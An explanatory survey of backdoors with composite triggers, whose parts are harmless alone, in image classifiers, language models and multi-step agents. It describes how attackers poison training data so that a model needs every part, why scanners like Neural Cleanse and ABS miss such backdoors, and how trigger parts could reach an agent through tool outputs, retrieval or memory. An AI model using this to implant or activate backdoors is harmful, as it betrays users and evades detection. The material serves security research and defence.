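# Backdoor triggers made of harmless parts, in neural networks and in multi-step AI agents

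## What a composite trigger is, and how an agent could meet one

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains or builds into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The model works as users expect on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to make them suspicious. Most research has used a single trigger, such as one sticker or one odd word. A composite trigger has several parts, each harmless alone, and activates the backdoor only when all of them are present.

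An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading web pages, files and databases along the way. The parts of a composite trigger could reach the model from different sources and at different times, and each would look innocent to anyone who inspected it. Spreading the parts out is also a weakness, because the backdoor stays dormant if any part fails to arrive.

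### A backdoor with one trigger

The classic example, a road sign, comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers a user who pays someone else to train an image classifier and then checks its accuracy on held-out images. A dishonest trainer wants the model to pass that check but fail in a chosen way on images that carry the trigger.

Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Training examples altered in this way to teach a model a backdoor are called poisoned examples. After training on the originals and the copies, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean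 images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned examples. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The user's check misses all this because the held-back images contain no yellow squares. A 0.7-point drop in average accuracy would not cause concern. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and a user who checked each class might have wondered why.

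An adversarial example also makes a classifier go wrong, but the attacker has not altered the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a modified test sample that causes misclassification or misbehaviour at deployment. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". *PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, points out that an effective adversarial perturbation takes computation, often with the model's gradients, while a backdoor trigger can be a plain block of colour because training has already tied it to the outcome.

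Readers are most likely to confuse a backdoor in a language model with prompt injection, which exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. For example, a web page may contain an instruction that the model follows as though the user had written it. The injected text works through its meaning, so it can work on a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor trigger may be meaningless. One practical test is to give the same text to an untampered copy of the model and see whether that copy also misbehaves.

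An attacker can also combine a backdoor with prompt injection. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the backdoored model follows an instruction hidden in the data when the trigger accompanies it, and otherwise answers the user.

### Triggers with several parts

Gu and colleagues define the trigger as a function that returns 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, the trigger doesn't have to be a single patch. For a composite trigger with parts A and B, the function is a logical AND, which returns 1 only if the input contains both A and B. For a model with two independent triggers, the function is a logical OR, which returns 1 if the input contains either one.

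| Part A | Part B | Composite trigger (A and B) | Two independent triggers (A or B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absent | absent | normal behaviour | normal behaviour |
| present | absent | normal behaviour | backdoor activates |
| absent | present | normal behaviour | backdoor activates |
| present | present | backdoor activates | backdoor activates |

A partial trigger is an input that contains some but not all parts of a composite trigger. A two-part trigger allows only two kinds, shown in the two middle rows. With *k* parts there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, of which one activates the backdoor, one contains no part, and the remaining 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 2 are partial triggers. Three parts therefore give six kinds of partial trigger, and five parts give thirty. The attacker wants normal behaviour on all partial triggers.

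Papers name these triggers inconsistently, and one with "multi-trigger" in its title is often about triggers that work independently rather than composite ones. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "composite trigger" for the AND and "multi-trigger" for the OR. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) calls the AND "N-to-One". *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) uses "multiple triggers" for triggers that each work independently, and contrasts them with the N-to-One kind in a footnote. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) also covers coexisting triggers, from as many as ten independent attackers in one model.

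A single neuron can compute the AND. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that computes either AND or OR, depending on its bias. Suppose the neuron receives 1 for each part that is present and 0 for each that is absent, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and becomes active when the sum passes a threshold set by the bias. With two parts and both weights equal to 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. If the weights are instead 2 for part A and 0.5 for part B, and the threshold stays at 1.5, part A alone brings the sum to 2 and activates the neuron, so part B is no longer needed.

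A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, but something like the lopsided case also occurs in language models. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a trigger that combined a short, rare string at the start of the input with an input length at or above a threshold. Their training mixture had 3,000 clean examples and 300 each of string only, length only, and both together. The examples with only one part were negative examples, paired with the normal answer. The model nevertheless began to react to the string when the input was still too short. Wen and colleagues call this "feature dominance" and attribute it to the string being a sharp, conspicuous feature and length a gradual one. They mostly fixed it by sampling more partial triggers with lengths close to the threshold. A model therefore has to learn to require both parts, and it may learn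 this badly. An experiment that tests only the full trigger cannot show whether the model requires both parts or reacts to just one.

A trigger can also depend on order or timing. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor placed partly in the hardware that runs the network. It distinguishes three kinds of trigger: combinational, whose parts must occur together; sequential, whose parts must occur in a given order; and temporal, which depend on elapsed time or the number of uses.

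In a split payload, the attacker divides the harmful instruction or program itself and relies on the model to put it back together. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a hiring assistant that reads résumés with fragments of a malicious prompt scattered through their sections, and acts on the whole prompt once it joins or summarises them. The parts of a composite trigger need not contain any of the attack's content, because the harmful behaviour is already in the model's weights. A split payload needs no backdoor because its fragments supply that content. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, showed that agents can act on instructions that reach them in fragments even when the attacker cannot change the model.

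### Three rates, on 100 invented inputs

Three measurements describe how well a composite backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the full trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs with only a partial trigger on which the backdoor activates anyway. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs with no part of the trigger. Suppose a researcher tests a backdoored classifier on 100 inputs:

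| Input contains | Number of inputs | Backdoor activates | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither part | 40 | 0 | 38 |
| part A only | 20 | 5 | 14 |
| part B only | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| both parts | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The attack success rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false trigger rate is 6 out of 40, or 15%, and clean accuracy is 38 out of 40, or 95%. Part A alone activates the backdoor 25% of the time and part B alone only 5%, a difference that the pooled false trigger rate doesn't show. These rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. With 18 successes in 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 70% to 97%.

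Published false-trigger rates can measure different things. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents with a single trigger, also reports a "false-trigger rate", but measures it on inputs with no trigger at all. By that definition the invented model scores 0 out of 40, which hides its problem with part A. Attack success rates also need to be compared with how often a clean model gives the attacker's target answer. In one of the classification tests by Wen and colleagues, a clean model gave that answer on 25% of inputs, because it was correct for some of them, so an attack success rate of 30% there would have meant very little.

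### Where outside text enters an agent

An agent repeats a short cycle of reasoning, action and observation. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for every occurrence of the word "error" in a certain file. This request is the instruction. The model first produces reasoning (it needs to find the file), then an action (a command that lists a directory). The computer runs the command and returns the listing, which is the observation. The model then reasons again using the listing, and the cycle continues until the task is done.

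Syros and colleagues write the same loop in symbols. At step *k* the model receives a context *c<sub>k</sub>*, made up of the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far, and produces an action *a<sub>k</sub>*. Executing the action yields an observation *o<sub>k</sub>*. The next context is the old one with the action and observation appended: *c*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *c<sub>k</sub>* ⊕ (*a<sub>k</sub>*, *o<sub>k</sub>*). The software that assembles the context and runs the actions is called the harness.

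Because the harness appends each step to the context, the parts of a composite trigger can arrive at different steps and still end up in the context together. A part that arrives at step 2 is still there when another arrives at step 9, unless the harness has shortened the history in the meantime. Experiments are needed to show whether the model has learned to react to parts so far apart.

Text that neither the user nor the developer wrote can get into the context by several routes:

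- **Tool outputs.** Every observation is one: a web page, a file, a database record, the reply of an outside service.
- **Retrieved documents.** In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component picks passages from a collection that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the context.
- **Stored memory.** Some agents save notes from one session and load them in another, so a part could wait there for its counterpart.

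Each route may include an intermediate filter, which is any component between the source and the model that can drop, rewrite or block content. A retriever may select a document containing one part of the trigger but miss the document containing another. A summariser may keep a page's meaning but lose the exact string, and a safety classifier may block the page. Every part of a composite trigger has to get past these components, while a single trigger only has to get past them once.

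The loop also makes "success" harder to define. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harness executes the action and the action has its intended effect. In one of their conditions, the model produced the attacker's action in 41.3% of trials, but the attack succeeded in 32.7%. Li and colleagues, who were testing a defence, use "success" to mean the share of attacks that escape detection, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

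### Two meanings of planting

The claim that an attacker "plants a backdoor through a tool output" can mean two things, and the evidence for them is quite different.

In delivery, the model already has the backdoor, and the attacker places trigger parts where the agent will read them. This requires what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, which is control over something the model takes in while in use. In implanting, the model starts clean, but the attacker's text ends up in data on which someone later trains it, and the training creates the backdoor. This requires training data control. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling implanting the "injection phase" (unrelated to prompt injection) and delivery the "activation phase".

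The experiment by Syros and colleagues is an example of delivery, although it involves training. Their attacker controls all of the fine-tuning, publishes the model, and then has no further control over it. The trigger appears later, in a tool result during a user's ordinary coding task. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of trials, but the model with that rate was trained on one poisoned example for every two clean ones, which is more influence than an attacker could get through a stray web page.

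Implanting a backdoor through tool outputs is difficult in conventional fine-tuning on records of agents at work, because the model learns to reproduce only its own turns and tool outputs serve as context. An attacker who controls only a tool output can get the trigger into the record, but not the response they want the model to learn, unless the recorded agent already did what the attacker wanted or someone edited the record. Pretraining on raw text is less restrictive because the model learns to predict all of the text, including whatever the attacker wrote.

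### What the different studies can show

Experiments on classifiers, beginning with a 2020 composite attack on image models, can show that a network learns to require every part of the trigger, and how often one part alone still sets it off. Experiments on language models can show the same for words scattered across a prompt or conversation, though the researchers usually place every part themselves. Agent experiments can test whether the parts still work when they arrive in tool outputs amid other text, and experiments with retrieval or memory can test whether the parts reach the model's context at all. To find out whether the parts can get past a filter along the way, researchers have to leave a working filter in place and count how often every part gets through. Testing whether an attacker could implant the backdoor requires a separate experiment that trains a clean model on data the attacker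 could plausibly have influenced. Field reports can establish that an attack has happened, but they rarely show how often such attacks fail.

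## Experiments on classifiers: two ordinary objects that together change the label

An attacker can use two things that the classifier already recognises as a trigger, instead of a yellow square. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a face recognition model trained to identify the actor Aaron Eckhart and the politician López Obrador correctly when either man appears alone, but to label a picture of both as a third person, Casy Preslar. Because the trigger is the combination of the two identities, almost any photographs of the two men will work. If a door lock relied on this model, the two men could open it as Preslar by standing in front of the camera together.

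Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network in full, has its training data and runs the training. An attacker could have this access if a client outsources the training to them, or if they retrain a public model and offer it for download. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the training data with images generated from the model itself. These images were too similar to each other, the backdoor worked poorly, and accuracy on normal inputs fell.

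### How the attacker builds the training set

The attacker picks two trigger labels, A and B, and a target label, C. To make each poisoned example, a program called a mixer combines an example of A with an example of B, and the attacker labels the result C.

Lin and colleagues wrote three mixers. One cuts two images in half and joins a half of each. They used it for German traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, because the object nearly fills the frame in both. The mixer for faces crops one face and pastes it beside the other. The mixer for news text splits two articles at punctuation marks and replaces part of one with part of the other, so the text appears to change subject.

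Every joined image has a seam where the pixel values jump, which ordinary photographs don't have. A network could therefore get all its training labels right by learning that a seam means C, without learning anything about A and B together. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues added "mixed samples", which are two images of the same class joined by the same mixer and labelled with that class. For example, half a dog joined to half of another dog is still labelled "dog". Seams then occur under every label, so a seam alone no longer predicts the label.

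When the trigger is an aeroplane and a car together, an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, labelled "aeroplane", is a negative example because it contains one part of the trigger and has the normal label. The dataset already includes thousands of these, whereas Wen and colleagues, whose trigger parts were a rare string and an input length, had to make their own. Mixed samples of aeroplanes add negative examples that also have the seam between joined images. However, no training image joins an aeroplane to a third kind of object.

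### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues tested four classification tasks and three object detection tasks. An object detector finds and labels several objects in one picture. It is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects in the right places without false detections. For the detection tasks, "attack success" in the table is the mAP on pictures with the trigger, scored against the attacker's label.

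| Task | Accuracy or mAP, clean model | Accuracy or mAP, backdoored model | Attack success | Poisoned share of training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 9% |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | 2.3% |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 0.08% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 9% |
| Detection (COCO) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 | 0.7% |
| Detection (VOC) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 1.1% |
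| Detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 | 0.2% |

The largest loss on normal inputs is 1.4 points, on ILSVRC. The paper's headline success rate of 76.5% averages all seven rows, even though some are percentages and others are mAP scores. The average for the four classification tasks alone is 85.5%.

The backdoor also worked when the input contained other content besides the trigger. The attack success rate was 81.7% when the two trigger faces were in the background of a photograph of another person. For news topics, it was 84.1% when the trigger passage was inserted into an article on another subject. Adding more people to the face trigger lowered the success rate only slightly, to 85.0% with three people and 83.6% with four.

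The paper gives no false trigger rate, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute. The face model has 1,283 labels, so if the test images are spread evenly, each person accounts for about 0.08% of them. The model could label every picture of Eckhart "Preslar" and its accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The four-person trigger has fourteen kinds of partial trigger, and ordinary test pictures cover only the four with one person.

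Some better evidence comes from a second face experiment, on verification. The model turns each picture into 1,024 numbers, and two pictures count as showing the same person if their numbers are close enough. Lin and colleagues found that pictures of both men together had numbers close to those for Preslar's pictures, while pictures of either man alone did not. They trained the model on one collection of faces and tested it on another with different people, where its accuracy was 88.6% and the attack success rate was 80.1%.

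The small shares of poisoned data also understate how much an attacker has to control. In the four tasks that used a mixer, Lin and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary training examples with mixed samples. The face model's training set had only 467 poisoned examples but nearly 300,000 mixed samples. The training program generated new mixed samples on every pass through the data, and it used a modified loss function that kept examples of A, B and C apart. An attacker who could only add a few hundred pictures to a public dataset could not make any of these changes.

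Photographs in object detection collections often contain several objects, so Lin and colleagues could pick out ones that already had both trigger parts and change the labels. In one COCO experiment, the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the detector reported a traffic light. The centre of the umbrella had to be above the top of the person, and the two had to overlap. In the example they print, the detector reports no traffic light for a picture with people and an umbrella that nobody holds overhead. Natural photographs gave a slightly higher attack score than mixer-made ones, 0.769 against 0.727. Other pairs worked less well. For example, getting the detector to report a keyboard and a mouse as a toaster scored 0.521.

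These detection results also show that the backdoor doesn't depend on the mixer at test time. The evidence for faces is thin. Lin and colleagues edited pictures by hand in Photoshop and got the target label for 8 of 9 pictures with the trigger alone and 7 of 9 with another person present. A result of 8 of 9 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to nearly 100%. They also triggered the umbrella backdoor with a few of their own photographs, and the topic backdoor with a few handwritten passages that changed subject with a phrase like "by the way".

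### A higher success rate for the wrong reason

Lin and colleagues' most useful experiment is an ablation, in which they left out one component of the training set at a time. They used the CIFAR-10 model, which labels an image as a bird when it contains both an aeroplane and a car. The last two columns give scores for pixel patterns and image filters from ABS, a backdoor scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Each score is the share of clean images that the model assigns to the target label when the reconstructed trigger is applied.

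| Training set | Accuracy | Attack success rate | ABS, pixel pattern | ABS, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 ordinary (clean model) | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| 25,000 ordinary, 25,000 mixed, 5,000 poisoned | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 50,000 ordinary, 5,000 poisoned | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 mixed, 5,000 poisoned | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |

Training without mixed samples raised the attack success rate from 80.8% to 98.4%, but the attack in effect went back to a single trigger, because the network had learned the seam where the mixer joins the two halves of an image. ABS reconstructed this seam as a straight line, and the network classified every clean image tested with the line as a bird.

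The attack success rate couldn't show that the model had learned the seam instead of the combination, because the test images came from the same kind of mixer as the poisoned examples and had the same seam. A test with partial triggers would have shown this. An image made by joining two aeroplane halves has the seam but only one trigger part, so a network that has learned the combination should still classify it as "aeroplane". A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a composite trigger, since the model with the higher rate in this case hadn't learned one.

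The fourth row shows that the normal training images also affect whether ABS flags the model. When all of them had a seam, ABS treated the seams as a kind of image filter and flagged the model again.

Lin and colleagues also retrained only the last layers of a clean network. The attack's success rate was 22.5% with one trainable layer, 62.8% with three and 77.0% with five. Learning the combination seems to require changes well below the output layer.

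### Why two scanners missed it

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, examines a trained model using some clean images. For each label, it searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, as small as possible, such that the model gives that label to almost any image *x* when it is changed to *x*(1 − *m*) + *pm*. Even a clean model has such patterns. For example, pasting antlers onto almost any picture may be enough for "deer". But in a model with a patch backdoor, the target label needs a much smaller pattern than the others because the backdoor provides a shortcut.

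Neural Cleanse tests whether a pattern is much smaller than the others by comparing its distance from the median size with the typical distance. Suppose five labels need patterns of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 12 pixels. The median is 70, the distances from it are 10, 0, 5, 10 and 58, and the median distance is 10. Multiplying 10 by the customary scaling factor of about 1.48 gives 14.8, so the 12-pixel pattern has an anomaly index of 58 ÷ 14.8, or 3.9. Neural Cleanse flags anything above 2. If the smallest pattern were 50 pixels, its index would be 20 ÷ 14.8, or 1.4, and the model would pass.

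The composite backdoor has no small pattern to find, because a pattern that turned any picture into a bird would have to contain most of an aeroplane and a car, or most of a bird. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had an index of 1.26 and the clean model 1.37. For traffic signs, the backdoored model had 1.60 and the clean model 1.57. The scan of the face model, which has 1,283 labels, had not finished after four days. Lin and colleagues also tracked the size of the smallest pattern during the search. It shrank quickly in a model with a patch backdoor, but in the composite model it stayed about as large as in a clean one. They found the same in ten more models.

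Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the activation of an internal neuron far above its normal level and checks whether the output shifts to one label. If it does, ABS builds an input pattern that activates this neuron and tries it on clean images. Models with patch backdoors often score above 0.9, but the composite model scored 0.22, slightly below the clean model. A patch makes some neurons respond far more strongly than usual, whereas a picture of an aeroplane and a car activates neurons that the network already uses for aeroplanes and cars. Lin and colleagues could run ABS only on CIFAR-10, because the available program supported no other dataset.

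They also proposed a defence in which the defender mixes random pairs of images from all classes and counts the labels the model assigns to the mixtures. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model labelled mixtures containing an aeroplane most often as "aeroplane" and next most often as "bird". It also labelled mixtures containing a car as "bird" unusually often. The defender infers from this that an aeroplane and a car together produce the label "bird". A score based on this comparison separated 4 clean models from 6 backdoored ones.

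Lin and colleagues point out that the method has serious limits. The defender has to guess how the attacker mixed the images, and the score stayed low when the defender joined the halves along a different line. The method is also slow, taking more than 11 hours on the face model. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, from 45 for ten classes to 822,403 for 1,283. Checking for three-part triggers with 1,283 classes would involve about 351 million triples.

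### Two later detectors

A scanner that allows larger patterns can find a composite trigger, but it will also find large patterns in clean models. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), two of whom had also worked on the composite attack, tried to distinguish triggers from the patterns found in clean models. They take a pattern that another scanner has found, which makes the model label images of a victim class as a target class, and check whether it consists of features that distinguish the two classes anyway.

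Ex-Ray tests whether a pattern is a backdoor or just a feature of the target class by swapping activations inside the network. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the victim class from the target class, meaning that swapping their values between a victim image and a target image also swaps the labels. It then repeats the search using victim images with and without the stamped pattern. If the two sets overlap heavily, the pattern is just a feature of the target class, such as antlers, and Ex-Ray does not flag it. If they overlap little, Ex-Ray reports a backdoor.

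Liu and colleagues tested whether ABS and Ex-Ray could detect the composite backdoor in 25 CIFAR-10 models, 5 of which had it. They let ABS search for patterns of up to 600 pixels, more than half of a 1,024-pixel image. On its own, ABS flagged all 25 models, so it did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. With Ex-Ray added, it flagged all 5 backdoored models and 4 of the 20 clean ones. For one backdoored model whose target class was bird, the reconstructed pattern had wheels.

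With only five backdoored models tested, finding all five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The method also raised one false alarm in five clean models, and at that rate anyone who scans many models would get many false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training a model to represent stamped images internally much like images of the target class. The false alarm rate rose to 65% at the strongest setting that still left a working classifier, although the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%. That test used an ordinary patch, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a composite backdoor designed to evade it.

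*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes Beatrix, a detector that examines inputs as they arrive. It records how the network's internal features occur together in a table called a Gram matrix. Each entry is calculated by multiplying the responses of two features at each position and adding up the products. If two features both respond as (1, 0, 1) at three positions of an image, their entry is 2. If the second feature responds as (0, 2, 0) instead, its total response is the same but the entry is 0. A picture of an aeroplane and a car that the network labels "bird" should have co-occurrences unlike those of real birds, even if no single feature is unusually strong.

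Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix mainly for triggers that change from one input to the next. On these it reached an F1 score of 91.1%, against 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. These figures don't show how well Beatrix would detect the aeroplane-and-car backdoor, because its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects and doesn't change with every input. The defender also needs more than a scan requires: access to the network's internal layers, a small set of clean images, and inputs with the full trigger among those the model is classifying. Beatrix therefore can't detect a backdoor that the attacker has not yet used.

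### Negative examples keep the parts from working alone

Lin and colleagues used natural objects as trigger parts. Other vision attacks use artificial patterns, for which the dataset contains no ready-made negative examples.

In 2020, Xue, He and colleagues introduced the N-to-One attack, in which a backdoor activates only when all N triggers are present. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Ni and colleagues described a later version that hides the triggers in different colour channels of an image. They report that the backdoor did not activate in tests on images with a trigger in only one channel.

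In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combined three faint alterations of the whole image: slight warping, a little noise and some sharpening. They noticed that a network may rely on one of the three and ignore the others, much like the "feature dominance" that Wen and colleagues saw in language models. Vu and colleagues therefore added negative examples, which are images with a single alteration and the correct label. The full trigger then succeeded on nearly 100% of images in all three datasets, but a single alteration still succeeded on roughly 20% to 40%. So the backdoor often works without all three parts, although Vu and colleagues take these results as confirmation that it requires all three.

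Their claim that the attack passes all known defences is also too strong. BTI-DBF, a defence that reconstructs the trigger, cut the attack's success rate to 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 9.0% on a face dataset. However, on a third dataset it also cut the model's accuracy from 59% to 16%.

Xia, Hong and Wang (2024), in *CBPF*, use composite triggers as a defence, and in doing so directly measure what happens without negative examples. They begin with a training set that an attacker has poisoned with an ordinary single trigger. After brief training, they select the 3% of images for which the network's top answer is furthest ahead of its second choice, which are mostly poisoned, and the 1% for which the lead is smallest, which are mostly clean. They stamp their own trigger on both groups, give the first group one new label and the second another, and train again. The attacker's pattern and the defender's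 together now form a composite trigger for the first new label. Finally, they stamp their own pattern on every training image and discard those the network assigns the first new label.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found 99.9% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly discarded 0.03% of the clean ones. It uses clean images with the defender's stamp as negative examples, which make up 1% of the training set. When Xia and colleagues left these out, the trigger often needed only the defender's stamp instead of both parts. The share of clean images wrongly discarded, which is equivalent to a false trigger rate, rose from 0.11% to 46.5% for one attack and approached 20% for two others. The method assumes that the attacker has poisoned at least about 3% of the data, and on one deeper network it found only 76% of the poisoned images from the hardest attack.

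Naturally occurring negative examples can also hinder an attacker. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) attacks a model that predicts where nearby vehicles will go, using a car driven by the attacker as the trigger. The first trigger was the car's position alone, which the model learned badly, most likely because the normal data already contained many cars in the same position with an ordinary outcome. Braking alone, at any position, was also hard to learn, and altering 30% of the training data raised the average error on normal traffic from 3.5 metres to more than 5. Braking at a set position worked with only 5% of the data altered and raised that error by less than a metre. A combination can thus be easier to learn than its parts if the combination is rare and the parts are common. But the paper tested the combined trigger against normal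 traffic and not against partial triggers, so the results don't show how often the model would react to a car that only brakes.

### Triggers split among several attackers

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages the results. Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack for this setting in 2020. Several malicious participants each train on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later shows the combined model the whole trigger. This looks like a composite trigger, and researchers long believed that splitting the trigger itself made the backdoor stronger. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes separate pieces as more effective than the full trigger and able to get past the server's protections.

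In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) attribute most of the split trigger's advantage to having more attackers. Earlier studies compared several attackers, each using one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker using the whole trigger, so the split attack also delivered more poisoned training. Lian and colleagues added the missing comparison, in which the same four attackers all use the whole trigger, and ran 875 training runs. The trigger was four short bars in a corner of the image. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. With equal tuning, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting helped most clearly when the pieces were far apart, in the four corners of the image.

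Their second result, which matters more for composite triggers, is that models trained on separate pieces respond to them in a way closer to a logical OR than to an AND. In these models, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. One would expect the higher figure from the training data, because every attacker taught the model that one bar means the target label, and nobody supplied an image with one bar and its correct label.

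Lian and colleagues also strictly define a trigger that needs all its parts. The full trigger must succeed at least 80% of the time, and no smaller combination of parts may succeed more than 20% of the time. None of the 180 models they classified met this definition, including those trained on the whole trigger. The attack of Vu and colleagues meets the first condition but mostly fails the second. The CIFAR-10 model of Lin and colleagues just meets the first, at 80.8%, and there are no published figures for the second.

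Few other researchers have tested single pieces of a trigger. Of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, only two report success rates for single pieces. They also examined fifteen papers that use the distributed attack as a test case for other attacks or defences, and none tested the pieces separately. A defence that removes the full trigger could in principle leave a working piece behind. This did not happen in their repair experiments, but they could only find out by testing the pieces.

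### All the parts in one picture

In the composite attacks on images described here, both parts of the trigger reach the network in a single input. Lin and colleagues varied the size and position of the second face, and the success rate stayed largely stable. They did not test removing it. There was also no step before the network that could remove the car from the picture and keep the aeroplane. A later attack on visual question answering comes closer to delivering the parts separately, because one is in the image and the other is in the question.

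The attackers in these experiments also had far more control over training than most people attacking an agent would have. Lin and colleagues chose the examples, the labels and the loss function. Vu and colleagues only supplied a poisoned dataset, but they altered a tenth of the images and added negative examples. Their results show that a network can learn to respond to a combination when someone carefully trains it to.

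## Experiments on language models: trigger words spread over a prompt or a conversation

A language model can receive text from several places, so the parts of a composite trigger can be in different fields of a prompt or different messages of a conversation. People use ordinary words all the time, unlike yellow squares, so a backdoor that activates on one of those words by accident will soon be discovered.

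### Two early attacks with combinations of words

Earlier attacks often used rare strings as triggers so that ordinary text wouldn't activate the backdoor by accident. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead defined triggers as logical combinations of ordinary words, using AND, OR or XOR (exactly one of the two). In their attack, the attacker publishes a tampered language model, which a user then adapts to a task such as spotting toxic comments. To make a poisoned example, they had a text generator write a fluent sentence containing both trigger words and inserted it into an ordinary comment.

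In models trained only on poisoned and clean examples, one word was often enough to activate the backdoor. Training was then changed to include two negative examples for every poisoned one, one for each trigger word. For a noun and a verb joined by AND, this raised accuracy on comments with only one of the words from 20% to 98% in XLNet and from 57% to 94% in BERT. The two-word triggers still succeeded on at least 86% of comments that contained both words, even when the user had retrained the whole model.

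A whole-sentence trigger has the same weakness. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) backdoored a film-review classifier with a sentence about watching the movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence succeeded on 96.0% of reviews. Shorter versions succeeded on 94.4% when they mentioned only the friends, 92.7% with only the weekend, and 39.6% with only the cinema. A clean model gave the attacker's label to 6% to 7% of the same reviews.

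Yang and colleagues introduced the false trigger rate for language models to measure this. They also introduced SOS, a training method that aims for a backdoor that activates only when all *n* chosen words appear. For each word, the attacker makes negative examples that contain the other *n* − 1 words. Five words therefore need five kinds of negative example, although there are thirty kinds of partial trigger. The method assumes that a model that learns to ignore four of the words will also ignore three, two or one. The negative examples must also come from texts with every label, because otherwise the *n* − 1 words would become a trigger for a second backdoor. During this training, SOS changes only the weights that represent the trigger words, called their embeddings. Yang and colleagues report that SOS has much lower false trigger rates than earlier attacks and similar success rates.

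### One word in the instruction and one in the input

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, moved the trigger words into separate parts of the prompt. Each prompt has an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and an input, which is the sentence itself. They did much of their testing on Emotion, a collection of short messages with six possible labels. There, the attack was meant to make the model answer "joy" when "instantly" appeared anywhere in the instruction and "frankly" appeared anywhere in the input. The attacker in this scenario offers a finished model to the public and so controls all of its training.

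The attacker trains on clean, poisoned and negative examples at once, and looks for the weights *w* that minimise the sum of three average losses:

E<sub>clean</sub>[*L*(*M*(*w*, *p*), *s*)] + E<sub>poisoned</sub>[*L*(*M*(*w*, *p*<sub>+</sub>), *s*<sub>+</sub>)] + E<sub>negative</sub>[*L*(*M*(*w*, *p*<sub>−</sub>), *s*)]

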